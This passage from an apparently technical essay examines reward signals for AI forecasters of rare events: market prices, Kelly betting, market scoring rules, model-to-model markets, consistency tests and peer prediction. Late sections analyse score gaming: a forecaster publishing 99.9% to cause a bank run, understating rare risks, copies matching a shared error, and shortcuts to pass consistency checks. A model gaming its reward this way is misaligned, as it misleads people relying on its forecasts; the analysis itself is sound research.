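These results show that fitting a curve to past prices doesn't reliably make new prices more accurate. They don't rule out a useful correction near 0, because average scores barely change when an estimate moves from 1% to 0.1%.

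### Profit from a fixed stake

The third option is to let the model bet and reward it for its profit. Suppose it buys one Yes contract if its forecast is above the price and one No contract if it is below. With Yes at 3.9 cents, forecasts of 0%, 0.1% and 3% all lead it to buy one No contract and earn the same profit. The forecast affects the reward only by being above or below the price. If we picture a scoring rule as a bundle of contracts, this bundle has contracts at only one price.

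Letting the model choose how much to buy doesn't help if the reward is still average profit. The model does best by buying as much as it can whenever the expected profit is positive, so the size of the bet adds no information beyond its direction.

A forecast can also be very inaccurate and still make money. If the true chance is 50% and the price is 45 cents, a trader who buys because the model's forecast is 95% earns 5 cents per contract on average, the same as with a forecast of 51%.

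This explains how Turtel and colleagues' model could profit in a trading simulation despite a worse Brier score than the market's. The simulation bought one contract per question and added a cent to each price to cover costs. The ReMax version made $52 on $433 of purchases, a return of 12%, while o1 made $39. Almost all the profit came from contracts priced between 40 and 60 cents, where the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than their prices implied. On contracts priced near $0 or $1, the bets did no better than chance, so the profit isn't evidence that the model could forecast rare events.

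### Growth under Kelly betting

Kelly betting sets the stake according to the forecast. It maximizes the average growth in the logarithm of wealth, as a trader with logarithmic utility would. If the forecast *x* is above the price *P*, the bettor stakes a share (*x* − *P*)/(1 − *P*) of their wealth on Yes. If *x* is below *P*, they stake a share (*P* − *x*)/*P* on No.

In the first case, a bettor who starts with $1 keeps (1 − *x*)/(1 − *P*) and spends the rest on Yes. If the event doesn't happen, that is all they have left. If it does, the contracts pay (*x* − *P*)/(*P*(1 − *P*)), and the total comes to *x*/*P*. Bets on No give the same two results. The growth in log wealth is therefore

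- ln *x* − ln *P* if the event happens
- ln(1 − *x*) − ln(1 − *P*) if it doesn't.

This reward is the model's log score minus the market's. The model can't change the market's score, so the reward is strictly proper, meaning the model does best by reporting its true belief. Even a badly biased price doesn't change the best report. In the example with a true chance of 0.1% and a price of 3.9%, copying the price gives a reward of zero, while a forecast of 0.1% gives about 0.035 per bet on average.

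Under Kelly betting, the bettor who said 95% when the true chance was 50% and the price was 45 cents would stake 91% of their wealth. Over repeated bets like this, their wealth would typically shrink by more than half per bet. For stated probabilities near 0, the Kelly reward has the same unlimited penalty as the log score.

*Forecast-Dojo* (2026) uses this difference in log scores to compare models with the market, after raising every probability below 0.1% to 0.1%. Ye and colleagues' model scored −0.73 before training and −0.40 afterward. Ignoring the effect of any minimum probability, someone who made full Kelly bets on its forecasts at the crowd's prices would typically have lost about half their wealth per forecast before training and a third after it. These models forecast past events from archived news. In March 2026, the developer who switched to training on outcomes entered a trained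 DeepSeek model in a live Metaculus contest, which involved no trading, and won a few hundred dollars.

Suppose two equally rich Kelly bettors trade with each other, and one gives an event an 80% chance and the other 40%. The price settles at 60 cents, the average of their beliefs, in line with Gjerstad's result. *Market Probabilities are NOT Real Probabilities* uses the same example to argue that Kelly bettors would recreate the favorite-longshot bias, but it gets a price of 66.7 cents because it makes the two bettors stake equal amounts of money, when they must buy equal numbers of contracts.

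#### Beliefs that lead to no bet

Trading costs remove part of the training signal. Suppose a taker can buy Yes at 4 cents or No at 97 cents. With Kalshi's standard fee, Yes costs 4.27 cents and No costs 97.20 cents. A model whose estimate is between 2.80% and 4.27% does best by not betting, so every forecast in that range earns zero. The reward is still proper, because misreporting the estimate can't raise the average reward, but it no longer distinguishes 3% from 4%.

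At low prices, the range of probabilities for which neither side is worth buying is much wider for long contracts. If money can earn 4% a year elsewhere, a one-year Yes at 3.9 cents is worth buying only above a 4.1% chance, and No only below 0.1%. That range includes most of the probabilities that someone asking about a rare event would want to tell apart. Ignoring the forgone interest would restore the training signal, but the reward would then be the log score minus the market's log score, rather than real trading profit.

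### Which signal suits which probabilities

The choice between outcomes and prices depends on whether noise or bias causes the larger error. The average of *n* independent outcomes with the same chance *q* has a typical error of √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*). A price with a bias of *b* stays wrong by *b* however many similar contracts the model sees. Outcomes therefore become more accurate once

*n* > *q*(1 − *q*)/*b*².

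| True chance | Price | Outcomes needed to beat the price |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 cents | 2,500 |
| 3.4% | 5 cents | About 130 |
| 0.1% | 3.9 cents | 1 |

The second row uses the average bias on Kalshi. In the last row, a single outcome has a smaller error than the price only because it is almost always No, and 0 is closer to 0.1% than 3.9% is. A model that learned about the event from that one outcome would estimate its probability as 0.

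For events with probabilities between about 20% and 80%, training on settled outcomes with a Brier reward is a good default, because both results are common and the method has improved several models. Market prices can speed up early training, especially when few questions have settled. These prices still need checking, since some mid-range Polymarket prices were wrong by 6 or 7 percentage points.

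For probabilities between about 5% and 20%, corrected prices look more useful for training than outcomes, provided that the correction also works on later contracts with the same subject and horizon. If the correction brought the table's 5-cent price within 0.4 percentage points of the true chance, it would take outcomes from about 2,000 similar questions to estimate that chance more accurately. No study described here has compared training on the two. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* calls for a related comparison of training with a proper score and correcting forecasts afterward, using the same data, model and computing budget.

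Uncorrected prices below about 5% are poor training targets, especially for contracts that settle months later. Frequencies from large groups of past events are better where they exist. For the prime minister's exit, a trainer could count how often heads of government have left office within four months, including in the decades before any market listed the question. Outcomes from recent markets can then test whether the model's small probabilities are roughly right as a group. The same advice applies above 95%, with Yes and No swapped.

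Trading profit is most useful for testing whether a model's forecasts contain information that market prices don't. It is useful mainly at middle prices, where trading costs are small compared with the possible gain. For training, the log score gives the same incentive as Kelly betting without fees, and it also works for events that no market lists.

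## Markets and consistency tests among models

Several models asked about the same rare event will usually give different probabilities. A market can combine these into one, but on an exchange a trader can correct a price only if someone else takes the other side of the trade. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, removed that requirement by turning a scoring rule into a market.

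### A market that pays for improvements

In a market scoring rule, a sponsor posts a starting probability, and any trader can replace the current probability with their own. Once the outcome is known, each trader receives the score of the probability they set minus the score of the one they replaced. With the log score, a trader who moves the price from *P*₀ to *P*₁ receives

- *b* ln(*P*₁/*P*₀) if the event happens
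- *b* ln((1 − *P*₁)/(1 − *P*₀)) if it doesn't.

The liquidity parameter *b* sets the size of the stakes. A trader can't change the starting price, so someone who trades once and wants only the highest average payment does best by moving the price to their own probability.

Most of the payments cancel, because each trader starts from the price the previous trader left. The sponsor pays only for the difference in score between the first price and the last, however many people trade. This is why Hanson (2007) says in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that groups cost no more than individuals. If *b* is $1,000 and the price starts at 50%, the sponsor can lose at most $693. If the price starts at 1%, the sponsor can lose up to $4,605, when traders become certain of the event and it happens.

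Traders deal with the sponsor's program, so they don't need a partner, pay no spread and can set any price between 0 and 1. But they still have to cover their possible losses. Suppose *b* is $1,000, the price is 1%, and a trader knows that the true chance is 0.1%. Moving the price to 0.1% earns $9.05 if the event doesn't happen and loses $2,302.59 if it does. The expected gain is

0.999 × $9.05 − 0.001 × $2,302.59 = $6.74.

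The trade ties up about $2,303, so the expected return is 0.29%. An investment earning 4% a year returns as much in about 27 days, so the full correction isn't worth making if settlement is further away. Even at 27 days, a trader who wants 4% a year does better to stop at a price of about 0.39%, because the last part of the price move earns the least. A larger subsidy doesn't help, since raising *b* increases the gain and the collateral in the same proportion.

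### Budgets that run out

Limited budgets also make it much easier to raise a longshot's price than to lower it. In the same market, a trader can raise the price from 0.1% to 9.6% with $100, but moving it back ties up $4,565. A few mistaken optimists can therefore keep a longshot overpriced, as they can on an exchange where traders have fixed budgets.

Models face this obstacle if they must spread limited money across many questions, because a dollar bet on one rare event can't earn anything on the others. Giving them a fresh budget for each question, large enough to cover the biggest possible loss, removes the obstacle. In training, the payment can be just a number, with no collateral, and the trainer can score questions about past events immediately.

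Two experiments set *b* to 100 but gave models different budgets. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) gave each model a fresh £1,000 for every market, so the models could easily afford the £230 that moving a price from 1% to 0.1% would tie up. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) gave each model $100 to last for 50 questions, which was too little to make that move at the start.

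Begin and colleagues also required each model to spend a share of its wealth equal to its confidence minus the price. If No cost 99 cents, a model with $100 that gave No a 99.9% probability would spend only 90 cents, which would lower the price of Yes from 1% to 0.991%. A market with this rule can't produce accurate small probabilities even if every model's own estimates are accurate.

### Models that trade with one another

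Galanis tested whether models could use others' trades to infer their information. Three yes-or-no signals together always determined whether a company's profit would exceed 1 million. In the easier versions, each of three models received one signal. In the hardest, each received two, like a person who can see whether others' faces are dirty but can't see their own.

In January 2026, the median market price for the right answer was almost 100% in the two easiest versions, 73% in the next and 50% in the hardest. The mean was far lower because some markets priced the wrong answer near 100%. In the hardest version, more than 19% of markets priced the right answer below about two in a billion. More trading rounds didn't help, nor did letting the models post comments. With three stronger models in April 2026, prices near 50% replaced the confidently wrong ones in the hardest version, but they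 still didn't identify the right answer. So a price near 0 in a market of models can come from a reasoning failure, even if no trader is short of money.

A market also adds little if its traders all make the same mistakes. Begin and colleagues had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, trade on questions about common misconceptions. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70, so by the formula for linked questions, ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty copies to hardly more.

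Training on human preferences appears to cause much of this. In one 8-billion-parameter model, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. The correlation between different models was about 0.40, which makes ten forecasters equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) describes a similar result without trading. When models could see each other's forecasts and revise their own, their log scores improved by about 0.02 in groups of different models, but not in groups of three copies of the same model.

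If ten copies of a language model all assign a 1% probability to a rare event whose true probability is 0.1%, trading among them will produce a stable price of 1%. Their agreement makes that price look more reliable than it is.

#### Letting models choose their influence

Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, ask each model for a probability and a wager, then average the probabilities using the wagers as weights. A model that wagers *w* receives

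*w*(*s* − *m* − *cw*),

where *s* is its score, *m* is a benchmark score based only on the other models' reports, and *c* is a constant. Its probability affects only *s*, so with a proper score it should be honest whatever it wagers. Its best wager is its expected advantage, *s* − *m*, divided by 2*c*, or zero if it expects to do worse than the others.

In experiments by Luo and colleagues, each model kept its forecasts fixed and trained a small network to choose wagers. The combined forecasts were about as accurate as those from methods that control all the models centrally. But the researchers use the Brier score, which gives a model that correctly forecasts 0.1% almost no advantage over models that forecast 1%. An advantage that small would be hard for the network to detect in noisy payouts.

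### Whether play money improves confidence

In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) asked three models to predict whether other models would solve math and logic problems. The models answered yes or no, and in one of the two conditions they also bet an imaginary currency at even odds. Accuracy was 81.5% with bets and 79.1% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance with nine runs per condition.

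Bets of 1,000 coins or less were right 74% of the time, and bets of at least 40,000 coins were right 99% of the time. But Todasco compared bets with plain yes-or-no answers, so the experiment can't show that bet size is more informative than a stated probability. The 99% figure is also imprecise, since two errors in 170 bets are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 4%.

The betting rules don't reward precision at the extremes either. As with other rewards for average profit, a model does best by staking the maximum whether its estimate is 99% or 99.9%, as long as its money lasts.

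Higher stakes don't seem to change the probabilities that models state. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that average stated confidence stayed nearly constant as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. The models also made poor use of that confidence when deciding whether to answer. These results are not evidence that play money makes stated probabilities more accurate, least of all near 0.

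### The missing test for longshot bias

None of these experiments tests whether model traders overprice longshots. Maresca's simulation comes closest, but it isolates the cost of waiting for settlement and doesn't compare longshots with favorites. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) put models in a laboratory market where human traders typically create bubbles. The models mostly kept the price close to the asset's known value, which suggests that the prospect of big gains affects them less than it affects people, but the asset wasn't a longshot.

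Bets on real sports offer at most weak evidence that models favor longshots. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) had four models bet on the tournament's 104 matches at real odds. Claude bet most often on draws and underdogs and lost 18.1%, while Grok gained 10.3%. Betting $100 on the favorite in every match would have won $1,041, more than any of the models made. But favorites won more often than their odds implied in this tournament, so we can't tell whether Claude lost because of a bias toward longshots or bad luck.

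Researchers could test, at little expense, whether scarce money leads models to overprice longshots. They could give models contracts with known probabilities of paying out, between 0.1% and 10%, vary whether budgets carry over, and compare the prices with the true probabilities. If longshots were overpriced only when budgets carried over, scarce money would be the likely cause. If they were also overpriced when budgets were reset, the models' beliefs or betting habits would be more likely causes.

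### Forecasts that a trader could exploit

Another test treats a model's forecasts as prices and looks for a Dutch book, a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. This test needs neither outcomes nor a working market. De Finetti proved in 1937 that a set of probabilities allows no Dutch book exactly when they are consistent with one another.

Suppose a model says there is a 1% chance that the prime minister will leave office between September 1 and December 31. Asked about each of the four months in a separate conversation, it gives a 0.8% chance of an exit in that month. At these prices, a trader buys the contract on the whole period for 1 cent and sells the four monthly contracts for a total of 3.2 cents. If the prime minister stays, none of the contracts pays. If the prime minister leaves in October, the trader collects $1 on the whole-period contract and owes $1 on the October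 one. Either way, the trader keeps 2.2 cents.

Splitting the event further exposes smaller errors. The period has 122 days, so a model that never answers below 0.1% would give the individual days a total of at least 12.2%. Detecting an error this small from outcomes would take thousands of questions. But the test doesn't show which answers are wrong. The monthly estimates might be right and the 1% estimate too low.

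Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, automated ten tests of this kind. One compares an event with its opposite, and another checks whether the chance of *A* times the chance of *B* given *A* equals the chance of both. They measure each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee in a logarithmic market with a *b* of $1. If a model gives an event probability *x* and its opposite *y*, that profit is

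−2 ln(√(*x*(1 − *y*)) + √((1 − *x*)*y*)).

A model fails the consistency test if a trader could make a profit of at least 0.01 from its answers, which is about the profit available when it gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%. This threshold is too lenient for rare events. If a model gives an event 1% and its opposite 99.9%, its answers imply two probabilities for the event, 1% and 0.1%, that differ by a factor of ten. The profit is only 0.0047, so the model passes. The profit formula is more sensitive to mismatches near 0 than near 50%, where the same 0.9-point mismatch gives a profit of just 0.00008.

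OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the test of opposites more than half the time. Across forecasters, violations of the conditional-probability test correlated with Brier scores at 0.92 and 0.71 on two sets of questions. Paleka and colleagues note that this is partly because better models do better on both measures.

#### How inconsistent recent models are

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked fifteen models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for the probability that a stock's next-day return would fall in each of 14 overlapping ranges, using a separate conversation for each range. They then calculated the largest guaranteed profit from betting against these probabilities, per dollar staked, counting each $1 contract as a dollar. In one case, a model gave two adjacent ranges 40% and 38.33%, which add up to 78.33%, but gave the combined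 range 81.67%.

The average profit per contract ranged from 0.2 cents against GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. This profit equals the smallest change that would make the forecasts consistent, measured by the probability that has to change most. In the prime minister's case, the profit is 2.2 cents on five contracts, or 0.44 cents each, so at least one of the five probabilities must be wrong by at least 0.44 percentage points. Even the 0.2 cents against GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent model, corresponds to an error of 0.2 percentage points, twice as large as a 0.1% chance.

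Irrelevant remarks, such as a user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, made the forecasts less consistent. Averaging five answers to each question helped little, because GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases. Asking about all 14 ranges in one prompt removed nearly all the inconsistency. A planner can do the same by asking for the monthly chances and the total together.

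#### Consistent and still wrong

The smallest change that makes the forecasts about the prime minister consistent gives 0.36% for each month and 1.44% for the whole period. If the true chance for the whole period is 0.1%, the new forecast is about 14 times too high, and worse than the original 1%. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several of their tests. When they adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove violations, the forecasts became more consistent on the tests used for the adjustment but not reliably more accurate.

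Failing a consistency test proves that a model's estimates contain an error, but passing one is only weak evidence that they are accurate. Training a model only to pass these tests would encourage shortcuts that make its estimates consistent with each other.

### Questions that may never settle

Consistency tests still work when the outcome is years away. Paleka and colleagues built a set of 3,000 tests on questions that settle in 2028, and Andrews and Sarkar asked about stock returns up to ten years ahead. Scoring rules and ordinary markets need an outcome, and some questions may never have one.

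Incentives are especially bad when the event is a catastrophe. If it would destroy the exchange or kill the traders, nobody could collect on Yes, so a trader who wanted only money would pay nothing for it, however likely the event. Similarly, a forecaster who expects to be scored only if the catastrophe doesn't happen gets the best score by reporting 0.

Peer prediction replaces the missing outcome with other people's reports. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use this idea in a market that stops with some probability after each report and pays all but a few participants according to the final prediction. If that prediction is *r*, a participant who reported *x* receives

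*r* ln *x* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *x*).

A participant does best by reporting the average value they expect *r* to have. Suppose you put the chance of an event at 1%, and expect later evidence to raise it to 10% one time in ten and lower it to 0 otherwise. You then expect the final prediction to average 1%, so your best report is 1%. Reporting your true estimate is best here because the last forecaster knows everything you know and more, and uses it correctly.

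Copies of one model don't meet that condition. Suppose the true chance is 0.1%, and one copy has worked this out but knows that all the others believe 1%. It expects the final prediction to be 1%, so if it reports 0.1%, it loses 0.014 on average compared with repeating the shared error. Under this formula, the highest possible reward is zero, and everyone can get it by agreeing on 0%. Using different models with separate evidence makes a shared error less likely, but models are still rewarded for matching one.

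*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, is more skeptical of ordinary markets that settle at their own final price, and compares them to a bubble with no underlying value. It describes a market on whether scientific studies would replicate, which predicted 75% of the results correctly. The organizers settled it at the final prices because the replications took too long, but the traders had expected to be paid based on the real results. The market's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how people trade when they know that only the final price matters.

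### Forecasts that change the outcome

Proper scoring rules also assume that a forecast doesn't affect what happens. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to McCarthy in 1956. The assumption fails for public warnings about a bank, because depositors who read them may withdraw their money.

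Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 50%, but a higher forecast starts a run that raises the chance to 99.9%. Forecasts of 2% and 99.9% would then both be accurate once published. The 99.9% forecast has a better expected Brier score (0.001 instead of 0.0196) and a smaller expected log penalty (0.008 instead of 0.098). A forecaster who cares only about its score should therefore publish 99.9%, even though doing so would almost certainly cause the bank to fail.

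Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast a fixed point if it still matches the forecaster's belief after publication. They show that the report with the best expected score generally isn't one. For example, let a forecast of *x* make the chance of failure

1% + *x*/2.

Suppose that reporting a probability *x* of failure makes the actual chance of failure 1% + *x*/2. Only a report of 2% matches the chance it produces, but the expected Brier score is 0.01 + 0.48*x*, which is lowest at *x* = 0. The forecaster therefore scores best by reporting that failure is impossible, although the chance after that report is 1%. Under the log score, the best report is about 0.3%, which produces a chance of about 1.2%. In this example, both scoring rules reward the forecaster for understating a rare risk, because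 reporting a higher probability would make the outcome less predictable.

For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that special scoring rules can bring the best report as close to a fixed point as we like if the forecast's influence is limited. They also prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. A report close to a fixed point is accurate but can still do harm, since 99.9% was a fixed point for the first bank. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) addresses that problem with a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate events under the paper's assumptions.

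Training a model on past events avoids rewarding it for forecasts that influence outcomes, because a new forecast can't change what already happened. That incentive can return if people act on a deployed model's forecasts and a trainer then rewards the model for how well those forecasts matched the results.
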